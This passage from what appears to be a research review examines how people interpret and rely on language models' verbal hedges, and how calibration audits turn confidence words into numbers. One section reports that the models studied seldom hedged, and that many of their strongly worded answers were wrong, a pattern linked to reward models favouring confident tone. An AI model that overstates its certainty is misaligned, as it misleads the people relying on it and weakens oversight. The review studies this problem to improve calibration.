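A much larger experiment found a weaker response to signs of confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most of the screenshots signalled high or low confidence through a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer itself. For the houseplant question, the confident version began "Plant experts agree", while the unconfident one said that few sources gave the same instructions.

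On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 on average when they came with a sign of high confidence and 3.62 when they came with a sign of low confidence. The four forms of the confidence signal did not differ significantly. People rated medical answers about 0.15 lower than gardening or physics answers, which is about the same as the difference between high and low confidence.

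The people in this experiment were also poor at spotting errors, even though one of the incorrect answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. Correct answers got an average rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so this is evidence about readers, not about any model's writing.

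The study design probably explains much of why Warren and colleagues' result differs from that of Steyvers and colleagues, who found a strong response to wording. Steyvers and colleagues had participants read 40 answers, some "sure" and some "not sure", so the contrast was easy to notice. Warren and colleagues showed each person one answer, so nobody could compare a confident reply with a hesitant one. Regular users see many answers, but if a model nearly always sounds confident, they have little to compare.

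People may also disagree about what a model's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who variously took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so no further checking was needed. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but someone who thinks 85% of the text is correct will look for errors differently from someone who thinks the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right.

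Experience alone may not correct such misjudgments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who were not told whether a model was right did not significantly adjust to how good it was.

The result of directly repeating the experiment with a current model is hard to predict. Higher accuracy would shrink the calibration gap even if readers judged the answers the same way, but readers would get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones only if the text became more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal confidence barely varies with its choice of hedge, which gives some reason to doubt that the text has become more informative.

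### Perceived confidence in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini phrase the right answers to multiple-choice questions at several levels of confidence. For each of seven languages, they selected 80 of these phrasings, 20 at each of four levels from lowest to high. They recruited ten native speakers per language online and asked them for the lowest and highest probability that the model seemed to assign to each answer. They told the speakers to judge only the wording, not whether the answer was correct. For "I am quite sure the answer is A", the instructions suggested 60 and 90 as an example.

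| Language | Annotators kept | Average range | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7–61.3% | 22.6 |
| German | 10 | 36.5–60.8% | 24.3 |
| French | 10 | 37.2–62.5% | 25.3 |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2–68.8% | 21.6 |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3–59.9% | 25.7 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3–65.6% | 24.3 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0–68.0% | 29.0 |

A single number leaves out the range of probabilities that a reader attaches to a phrase. An average reader's range for one phrase is about as wide as the 25 percentage points that the American intelligence rules allow for "likely".

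The languages differed most at the extremes. Language accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in ratings at the lowest level and 36% at the highest, but only 14% at the moderate level. Italian and Hindi speakers gave weak phrases higher values, and Japanese speakers gave strong phrases lower ones. One step above the lowest level, however, English and German speakers gave higher values than Italian and Hindi speakers, according to the paper's table of comparisons.

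These differences could come from the phrases as well as the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote new phrases in each of the seven languages instead of translating a single set. If its least confident Italian phrases expressed more confidence than its least confident English ones, Italian readers would give them higher values even if they interpreted hedges the same way English readers do. To separate the two causes, researchers would need bilingual readers to rate matched phrases in both languages.

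The result matters to an overseer whichever explanation is right, because Italian readers perceive more confidence than English readers when the same model aims for the same low level of confidence. This result alone doesn't show whether they also rely more on the answer.

The response scale may have blurred the distinction between how confident people thought the model was and how confident they were in the answer themselves. The ends of the slider were labeled "Definitely incorrect" and "Definitely correct", which describe the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. All of the answers were correct, so anyone who recognized the right answer and let this influence their rating would have given a higher one.

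### Turning readers' ranges into a distribution

To summarize the ranges for each phrase, Terranova and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at probability p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). With α = 8 and β = 2, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.12. The curve leans to one side, with a longer tail toward low probabilities, which suits a phrase like "quite sure".

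The fitting method scores a curve by how much of its area falls inside each reader's range. For α = 8 and β = 2, the share of the area below p is 9p⁸ − 8p⁹. This is 0.775 at p = 0.90 and 0.071 at p = 0.60, so 0.704 of the area falls inside the range of a reader who answers 60–90%. The method then searches for the α and β that maximize the product of these shares. Here are two candidate curves for three imaginary readers.

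| Reader's range | Share captured, α = 8, β = 2 | Share captured, α = 7, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 80–95% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 50–75% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Product | 0.097 | 0.093 |

The first curve wins narrowly. A computer continues to adjust α and β until it finds no improvement.

When readers' ranges overlap, this method can understate how vague they found a phrase. Suppose the third reader had answered 70–90%. All three ranges would then include the probabilities from 80% to 90%, and a curve within that interval would have nearly all its area inside every range. The narrower the curve, the closer the product gets to 1, so the best fit is a spike, even though each reader gave a range at least 15 points wide. The computer may stop before it reaches the spike, but the curve's width then depends on where the search began and ended. The fitted spread is therefore a better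 guide to disagreement between readers than to how vague each of them found the phrase. The researchers kept the original ranges, which show both.

For 11% of the phrases, the readers' ranges split into groups that did not overlap. In English, 8 of the 11 splits were due to one unusual reader. The other three were "I barely have any confidence in this", "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". Japanese had the most splits, at 25% of phrases, and eight of them had at least two readers in the smaller group. Some of these phrases combined two signals of doubt, such as one that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a." Some readers took this as almost no confidence and others as low to moderate confidence, which is direct evidence of the difficulty with doubled hedges that Kent worried about. A single beta curve describes such a split badly because its peak tends to fall between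 the two groups, where few readers placed their answers.

### The readers who were left out

Before fitting the curves, Terranova and colleagues removed annotators who failed an attention check by giving a high-confidence phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-confidence phrase a maximum above 60%. An online study needs some such rule because careless participants can move the sliders at random. But this rule also removes people who sincerely read the phrases in unusual ways, and those readings are part of what the study set out to measure. For example, someone who takes a high-confidence phrase to mean 35–70% would fail.

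The rule removed 6 of the 70 annotators: three Hindi speakers, two Chinese speakers and one Japanese speaker. It removed nobody who read a European language. If the Hindi speakers failed because they gave weak phrases high values, they were the clearest examples of the pattern the study reports for Hindi. The same would be true of the Japanese speaker if that person gave strong phrases low values. In that case, the published results understate both the differences between languages and the disagreement among speakers of each of these three languages.

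Erratic ratings may also come from phrases that no native speaker would write. The researchers checked samples of the English and Italian phrases directly, but relied on translation back into English and on a second model for the rest. Removing people who repeatedly contradict themselves, for example by rating "certain" below "unsure", would exclude careless participants without assuming what either word means.

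## Experiments on whether people rely on hedged answers

Someone who thinks a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right still has to decide whether to use it, and experiments on reliance study that decision. Participants typically see all or part of a reply, then either accept the answer or look it up. These choices are closer than probability ratings to what matters in oversight, because an unchecked error can do harm however likely the reader thought the answer was to be right. But they reveal less about how the reader understood the model's words.

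### From a probability to a choice

Several of these experiments use a simple game. Relying on a right answer earns a point, relying on a wrong one loses a point, and looking the answer up scores nothing. If a reader gives the answer a probability p of being correct, the expected score from relying on it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so a reader at 0.55 and a reader at 0.95 should make the same choice. If a wrong answer costs L points instead of one, relying pays only when

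p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 0.90. Someone who gives the bridge answer a probability of 0.80 should rely on it in the first game and look it up in the second, although "likely" means the same to them in both.

People rely on an answer when their confidence in it is above their threshold for relying on it. If 68% of people rely on answers that begin "It is likely", that doesn't mean they read "likely" as 68%. Experimenters seldom know people's thresholds, so a reliance rate alone can't show whether anyone misunderstood the model.

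### Relying on an answer without seeing it

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported the first detailed figures in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They collected phrases from nine 2023 models in the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families and showed them to 25 people in the United States. Each participant saw 106 questions about little-known capital cities, with only the opening of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Because the answer was hidden, they had little besides the wording to base their choice on.

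People relied on replies that expressed strong confidence 89% of the time and on those that expressed uncertainty 10% of the time. They relied on replies with no marker of either, such as "The answer is...", 86% of the time. People differed on whether to rely on replies that expressed moderate confidence.

| Opening of the reply | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
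| Maybe it's | 16% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| It's very likely it's | 56% |
| It is likely it's | 68% |
| Undoubtedly it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Each row represents about 25 choices, so the higher figure for "likely" than for "very likely" is probably due to chance. Seventeen people relied on "likely" and six on "probable", a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. People usually assign nearly the same probability to the two words, so a table of average probabilities would not have predicted this difference. The awkward phrase "It is probable it's" may have made some people less willing to rely on the answer.

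The 10% figure may also overstate how much people respond to hedges. Most of the openly uncertain phrases contained two signals of doubt, as in "I can't guarantee, maybe it's". When the phrase was a milder "I think it's", which is common in real replies, the group split almost evenly over whether to rely on the answer.

### Why the models hedged so little

People's high reliance on unmarked answers is a problem if models leave out hedges they should include. The nine models seldom hedged unless the prompt asked them to. When asked, they used strengtheners more often than expressions of doubt, and 47% of their strongly worded answers were wrong.

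Zhou and colleagues traced this partly to training on human preferences. In this training, people choose the better of two replies, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. One open-source reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to replies that expressed no level of confidence, 0.82 to those that expressed certainty and −1.86 to those that expressed uncertainty.

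The human choices used to train such models show the same pattern, but much more weakly. In four sets of preference data, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people did not simply prefer a confident tone. These figures don't show that people disliked the hedges themselves, because a reply that hedges may also be less complete or less accurate. Testing that would require an experiment comparing otherwise identical replies with and without a hedge.

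### The same phrase from a different assistant

In a follow-up, *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people rely on the same words to the same degree in different settings. They ran three experiments with 50 people each, again showing only the opening of each reply. Participants dealt with two or more AI agents in one sitting, so the researchers could compare each person's choices across agents.

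In one experiment, two agents used the same 20 moderate phrases, but the confident agent mixed them with strong phrases and the hesitant agent mixed them with weak ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the hesitant one. "I think" seems to sound like an admission of doubt next to "I'm certain", but fairly confident next to "I'm not sure".

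The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's t value of −62 implies. A value that extreme is plausible only if the researchers ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages per agent instead of the choices themselves, and more resampling would have moved it even further from zero. A simple comparison of the 1,000 choices per agent gives a t value of about −2.2, near the usual threshold for significance.

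Subject matter had a similar effect. Participants relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. They relied on openly uncertain replies 14.6% of the time in mathematics, twice the 7.3% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation. These participants may still be reading the hedge correctly, since someone who expects a model to be better at mathematics has a reason to trust its doubtful answers there more, though whether that reason is good depends on the model.

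In *Rel-A.I.*, adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of only 1.7 points, which could be chance in a group of this size. The paper's largest figure is the 30% difference between participants who came to see the greeting agent as more competent and those who did not. People who rely on an agent may rate it as competent for reasons other than its greeting, so this difference doesn't show that a friendly greeting makes anyone rely on an agent 30% more.

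### Hedges in front of a full answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges as they normally appear, with an answer and often with reasons and links. In September 2023, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For one group, a randomly chosen half of the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

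| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Agreement with the AI overstates reliance on it here, because people can reach the same answer by themselves. Participants without the AI gave its answer 58% of the time. They also did best, but this is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI answered correctly only half the time.

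Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because only the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group that saw no hedges. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and unhedged replies are compared within each group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement more (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5% to 73.4%), which suggests the opposite conclusion.

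One explanation is that "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the speaker, while "It's not clear" makes them doubt only that answer. People in the first-person group rejected 44% of wrong replies that had no hedge, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group without hedges. They were also less willing to use the system in future. When participants explained why the AI had hedged, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The researchers did not plan these comparisons as a test of this explanation, but if it is right, an impersonal hedge would be better for drawing attention to one doubtful answer.

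Hedges also made people do more of their own research. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. But a few participants thought the AI hedged to seem thoughtful or to avoid liability, and someone who takes "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check more carefully.

Xu, Song and Lee, in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), compared high, medium and low levels of expressed uncertainty. Their 156 participants played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with help from a simulated language model. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the model's advice was accurate.

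If people like a moderately unsure tone from both an accurate model and an inaccurate one, the tone isn't helping them tell the two apart, so their preference isn't a good reason for models to always use it.

### Reliance in four languages

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, drawn from 60 hard geography questions. As in *Rel-A.I.*, they saw only the opening of each reply and chose whether to use the answer or look it up.

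The researchers then estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o in English, the estimate is 0.6634 × 0.1126, or 7.47%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded answers | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o's error rate on such answers | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
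| Estimated risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The Japanese risk is 1.57 times the English one. Reliance accounts for a factor of 1.19 and the error rate for 1.32, so more of the difference comes from the model's errors than from how people respond to its words. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the estimated risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

This calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. If they instead relied on 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, their overall reliance on GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers would be 66.6%, almost exactly the observed rate, but the risk would be 0.40 × 0.1126, or 4.5%. Participants who never saw the answers could not have relied more on the right ones. In Kim and colleagues' group without hedges, people could read the replies, and they agreed with 88.5% of the right ones and 67.0%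 of the wrong ones.

The two rates also come from different questions, reliance from geography trivia and error from an exam-style test that covers dozens of academic subjects. Their products are therefore more useful for ranking models and languages than for forecasting how often someone will act on a wrong answer.

The measure also leaves out hedged answers, which were common in Japanese. When GPT-4o was prompted to express confidence, 59% of the expressions it produced in Japanese were weak. Japanese speakers were more likely to rely on answers with weak phrases in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may protect them less than it seems to. A common weak phrase, "to omou" (roughly "I think"), may be so routine that readers hardly notice it.

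Reliance can also differ from perceived confidence. In the seven-language study, Japanese speakers gave strong phrases lower probabilities than other readers did, but in this study people relied on strong phrases more in Japanese than in English. The two studies used different phrases and participants, but their results are still a reason not to infer one measure from the other.

### Whether people check the right answers

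A warning is most useful if it makes people check the answers that are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded what people checked. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could open links or use a search panel before deciding.

The study expressed uncertainty through graphics and numbers instead of verbal hedges. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole reply. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw a heatmap that colored individual words by the model's uncertainty about them, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

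| Uncertainty shown | Searched when AI was right | Searched when AI was wrong | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 33% | 82% | 47% |
| One score | 22% | 33% | 77% | 56% |
| Diagram of arguments | 15% | 32% | 82% | 51% |
| Heatmap of words | 35% | 37% | 88% | 58% |

Villavicencio and colleagues stress that the diagram reduced checking, but the effect differed between searching and opening links. Searching became better targeted. Nearly all of the reduction was on right answers, so people who saw the diagram searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They also opened fewer links, and this drop was larger on wrong answers (from 85% to 37%), where checking was needed, than on right ones (from 39% to 20%). The heatmap did not significantly reduce either kind of checking. It made people more likely to agree with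 the AI overall, perhaps because a word can be hard to predict without being factually doubtful.

Better-targeted searches did not significantly improve accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People who saw the diagram still didn't run a search to check two thirds of the model's wrong answers, and searching didn't always settle a hard medical question. One participant reported checking carefully and being highly confident but got only half the questions right. The model's uncertainty scores may also have been too low on its wrong answers, which would have given even attentive readers little warning.

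Long answers make it harder to choose what to check. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and a reader has time to check five. Checking at random would find one error on average, while a reader with a perfect guide to which claims are wrong would find all four. A single "I may be mistaken" at the top doesn't help the reader choose which five to check.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long texts from a language model and mark whatever seemed uncertain. The readers became suspicious of very specific details, vague explanations and apparent contradictions. They also had trouble deciding how much text a doubt applied to, and one reader wasn't sure whether they were uncertain about a passage.

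The researchers then built U-Lens, a tool that ranks doubtful content for checking, gives reasons for concern and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, U-Lens helped them verify content more efficiently and divide their effort better than a system that only displayed confidence cues. This is the more encouraging of the two 2026 studies, but it is small, and the designers tested their own tool. It also suggests that people need more than an indication of uncertainty, since a ranked list saves them from working out which of many hedges matters most.

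### Ignoring hedges and rejecting good answers

Readers can fail to benefit from a hedge by accepting a wrong answer despite it or by rejecting a right answer because of it. Both occur in Kim and colleagues' data.

| Type of hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without hedge → with hedge | Right answers rejected, without hedge → with hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| Impersonal | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |

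In Kim and colleagues' study, ignoring the hedge was the more common failure. Even with a warning, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. In the trivia experiments, people relied on replies that expressed uncertainty only about one time in ten. The main reason for the difference is probably that Kim and colleagues' hedges came before a fluent medical explanation with links, while the trivia players saw only the hedge. The trivia results therefore probably overstate how much hedges protect people in ordinary use.

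Whether hedging helps on balance depends on how often the hedged answers are right. An impersonal hedge reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and increased the rejection of right ones by 11.7. If both errors are equally bad and a share a of the hedged answers is right, the hedge reduces errors overall only when

(1 − a) × 15.2 > a × 11.7

Saying "It's not clear" makes readers more accurate when fewer than about 57% of the model's answers are right. For the first-person hedge, the limit is about 74%. If these effects carried over to other questions, a model that said "It's not clear" about answers that were right 80% of the time would make its readers less accurate. The estimates are rough, but they show why a model shouldn't hedge every answer as a precaution.

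Errors are rarely equally bad, though. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the limit for the impersonal hedge would rise to about 0.80. In Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no task, rejecting a right answer meant giving a wrong one, but an overseer who doubts an answer can often check it and lose only the time that takes.

Looking up an answer that turns out to be right can also be sensible. Of the openly uncertain answers from Zhou and colleagues' nine models, 32% were right. Someone who relied on a hundred of them would gain 32 points and lose 68, but would lose nothing by looking them all up. Looking them up would mean rejecting 32 right answers, but it would be odd to call that a misunderstanding of the hedge.

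The trivia games can't show what people would do when checking takes effort, because participants who clicked "I'll look it up myself later" never had to look anything up. In *Rel-A.I.*, participants also knew that their scores didn't affect their pay. People might rely on answers hedged with "I think it's" far more often if checking meant an hour of reading, or far less often if a mistake could get them fired.

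### Fifty rounds with feedback

Most of these experiments also gave people no chance to learn whether a model's hedges were reliable. Zhou and colleagues gave people that chance in a longer version of the Marvin game. Groups of 25 people played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each choice whether it had been right.

For one group, Marvin was always right when it sounded certain and always wrong when it sounded unsure. These players quickly learned to follow its wording and made the better choice 97% of the time. For two other groups, the wording was misleading in five of the first 20 rounds and reliable in the last 30. In those five rounds, one group saw an overconfident Marvin that gave wrong answers in confident language, and the other saw an underconfident Marvin that hedged right answers.

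| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Better choices, first 20 rounds | Better choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident in five | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident in five | 66% | 98% |

A player who followed the wording exactly would have scored 75% in the first 20 rounds and 100% in the last 30. Players who had met the underconfident Marvin recovered almost completely, but even 30 rounds of reliable wording were not enough for those who had met the overconfident one, who also became somewhat more willing to rely on uncertain answers, all of which were wrong. A few confident mistakes seem to have made them take all of Marvin's wording less seriously. Zhou and colleagues note that Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similar lasting effect in 2023 with an AI that stated its confidence in numbers.

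This suggests that the underuse of hedged answers is easier to correct than the damage from false confidence. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since participants lost a point for relying on a confident wrong answer but only missed gaining one for looking up a hedged right answer. The researchers also removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to screen out careless ones. That could have excluded people who tried but failed to learn what Marvin's words meant, so ordinary users might adapt less well than these results suggest.

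The game also gives some evidence about the assumption in Rathi and colleagues' risk measure. In the first 20 rounds with the overconfident Marvin, players relied on 73% of the wrong confident answers and 81% of all confident answers, which implies that they relied on about 85% of the right ones. People who can see an answer are therefore somewhat less likely to rely on it when it is wrong, even on questions chosen to be hard.

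Fifty rounds in one sitting is still very different from months of use. Marvin's players learned the truth after every choice, whereas someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking may never find out that it was wrong. The experiment on consistently wrong assistants suggested that people may not adjust without such feedback, so the habit of relying on unhedged answers may last much longer outside the laboratory.

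## Calibration audits that turn words into numbers

People seldom find out how often the answers a chatbot calls "likely" are right, but an auditor with an answer key can count them. If 68 out of 100 are correct, the chatbot's "likely" answers are 68% accurate. To judge whether it used the word too freely, the auditor also needs to know what probability "likely" stands for, which the count can't establish.

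### The steps of an audit

Most audits of verbal confidence follow five steps:

1. Put questions with known answers to the model and collect its replies.
2. Find the words in each reply that express confidence.
3. Map these words to a number.
4. Group the replies that have the same expression or similar numbers.
5. Compare each group's number with its share of correct answers, which tests calibration, or with the model's internal confidence, which tests faithfulness.

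The third step depends on human readers, because the number assigned to "likely" matters to an overseer only if somebody takes the word to mean that number. A table fitted to the model's own accuracy, such as VOCAL's, doesn't account for how people interpret the words, so the model's wording will look well calibrated on similar questions even if it badly misleads people.

Suppose models X and Y each mark a third of their answers "almost certain", a third "likely" and a third "roughly even". An auditor could convert these terms to numbers using the midpoints of the ICD 203 ranges, Kent's chart (treating "likely" as his "probable") or the average readings of the British analysts described earlier.

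| Expression | X correct | Y correct | ICD 203 midpoint | Kent | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 97% | 93% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Likely | 68% | 75% | 67.5% | 75% | 74% |
| Roughly even | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Average error, model X** | | | 0.2 points | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| **Average error, model Y** | | | 3.8 points | 0 points | 1.7 points |

By the ICD 203 midpoints, model X is almost perfectly calibrated and model Y is clearly worse. The same answers make model Y the better calibrated of the two if the words are converted with Kent's values instead. Model Y is also better calibrated by the British analysts' readings, so an auditor who used ICD 203, the official American scale, would recommend the model that those analysts would misjudge more.

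Much of the reversal comes from treating the midpoint of a range as the exact meaning of a word. If the auditor counts only how far a value falls outside the official range, the only miss under ICD 203 is model Y's 93% for "almost certain", which is off by two points. All of both models' values fall within Kent's ranges.

Discrimination is the same under all three sets of numbers, with an AUC of 0.76 for model X and 0.74 for model Y, because all three put the expressions in the same order. This makes AUC the safer measure when people don't agree on which set of numbers to use, although it can change if two sets order the expressions differently, for example if only one puts "I think" above "probably".

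Real audits have sampling error too. With 100 answers per expression, the share of "likely" answers that are correct would typically vary by four or five percentage points by chance, so an auditor would need several hundred answers to reliably distinguish model X's 68% from model Y's 75%.

### Fixed tables

A fixed table takes little compute, and anyone can look up its number for "probably" and object to it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 ways to estimate a model's confidence from its output alone, including a fixed table. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, on three sets of open-ended questions. The results below are averages over the models and question sets.

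| How the model gave its confidence | AUC, one reply | ECE, one reply | AUC, five replies | ECE, five replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In words, scored with a fixed table | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| As one number | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| As a number for each of two answers | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| As numbers for several answers, adding up to 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Wang and Zhang infer from the weak results in the first row that verbal expressions are hard to map reliably to numbers. But the second row is the closest comparison, since the model also rated a single answer there, and it differs from the first by only 0.02 on both measures. The last two rows probably have a larger advantage because the model had to compare alternatives, which the prompt for words did not require.

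The table's exact values can't explain the low AUC either, because AUC depends only on their order. Either the table ranks some expressions wrongly or the models' choice of words reveals little about whether their answers are correct. An audit that uses only one table can't distinguish between these explanations.

Asking five times and combining the replies improved the AUC of confidence stated in words far more than switching to a single number did, though someone who reads only one reply doesn't get this benefit. The combined replies reached an AUC of 0.79, slightly above the averages of 0.76 to 0.78 for methods that ignore stated confidence and measure only how much repeated answers differ.

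### A language model as judge

A table that maps phrases to numbers can't score "I'm fairly sure, though I may be mixing up two bridges" unless someone has listed that phrase. Yona and colleagues instead used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to read each question and answer, extract the claims and score the decisiveness of each for the faithfulness measure.

To check the judge, the researchers rewrote 100 answers to include familiar hedges such as "highly likely". The judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with a survey of human readers. This is reasonable evidence that the judge matches average readings of common phrases, but it doesn't show how well the judge handles unusual ones, which are the main reason for using it.

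Simply averaging faithfulness over all answers can flatter a model that never hedges. If its internal confidence is 0.95 on nine questions out of ten and 0.55 on the other, and every answer sounds fully certain, its average faithfulness is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91

A model's overall score can look excellent even if the model gave no warning about its one doubtful answer. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten groups by internal confidence and weighted each group equally. With this method, a model that always sounds certain and one that hedges at random both score about 0.5.

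With an ordinary prompt, the five older models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking the models to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things, but most scores stayed close to 0.5. The models often hedged when their internal confidence was high and answered without hedging when it was low.

Unlike a table, a judge may know the correct answer, and this could bias its scores. Belem and colleagues found that language models give lower numbers to a speaker's "likely" when the statement is false. If a judge does the same, it will give wrong answers lower confidence scores than their wording warrants, and the audit will overstate how well the model's hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. Auditors could test for this by swapping correct answers for incorrect ones, keeping the hedges the same, and checking whether the judge's scores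 change.

### A predictor trained on human ratings

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict how confident a whole sentence sounds to people. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded from 0 to 100, with five people rating each sentence.

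The paper tested several methods on 1,622 sentences, using the average human rating as the correct value. The typical error here is the square root of the paper's reported average squared error.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5 with a simple request for a score | 13.5 points |
| Predictor trained on the levels that models were told to write at | 9.2 points |
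| Predictor trained on human ratings | 7.1 points |

The predictor also runs on an ordinary computer in about a second, whereas GPT-5 took over ten minutes and cost about three dollars to score one set of answers with the decisiveness prompt.

Part of GPT-5's disadvantage may come from a difference in instructions. The decisiveness prompt assigns 1.0 to a reply that declines to answer, while the human raters were told to give such replies 0. Yona and colleagues excluded these replies, so the rule did not affect their scores. In this comparison, the 11 refusals among the 1,622 sentences could account for up to a quarter of GPT-5's squared error. Without them, its typical error would still be about 15 points.

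The prompt also contains its own small word-to-number mapping. One of its examples scores "I think" at 0.8, while Duan and colleagues' table of human scores puts it at 0.63. A judge that follows the example will rate the phrase as more confident than most people do.

The human ratings have a similar problem, because the workers' instructions listed scores of 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "It might have been". The workers also rated how confident a sentence *sounds*, from "very uncertain" to "very confident", and the researchers treated these ratings as probabilities. Someone who gives a sentence 50 because it sounds moderately confident may not think the writer sees a 50% chance of being right.

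The most serious weakness is how the researchers handled disagreement. They kept only ratings close to the average that the most reliable workers had given for each level, which left 12,762 of 50,000, and then tested the predictor only on sentences with at least three remaining ratings. The filter surely removed some careless answers, but it also removed sincere ratings from readers who find "I believe" weak. It makes the test easier too, because a predictor that only recognizes which of the five levels a sentence belongs to will land near the remaining ratings. The predictor's error of 7 points is therefore its distance from a filtered average, and individual readers' ratings will often be much further from its predictions. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an average is a poor stand-in for the truth, and give "I believe the answer is apple" as a sentence that people could reasonably put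 at either 30% or 70%.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, preserve people's disagreement about what a phrase means by giving it a distribution of values. They fit a beta curve, the same family that Terranova and colleagues used, to the numbers that survey respondents assigned to the phrase. Each audited answer then counts partly toward several groups instead of wholly toward one.

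Take a phrase with the curve from the earlier example (α = 8, β = 2, mean 0.80). An answer with this phrase counts as

- 0.23 of an answer in the group from 0.9 to 1.0,
- 0.34 in the group from 0.8 to 0.9,
- 0.24 in the group from 0.7 to 0.8,
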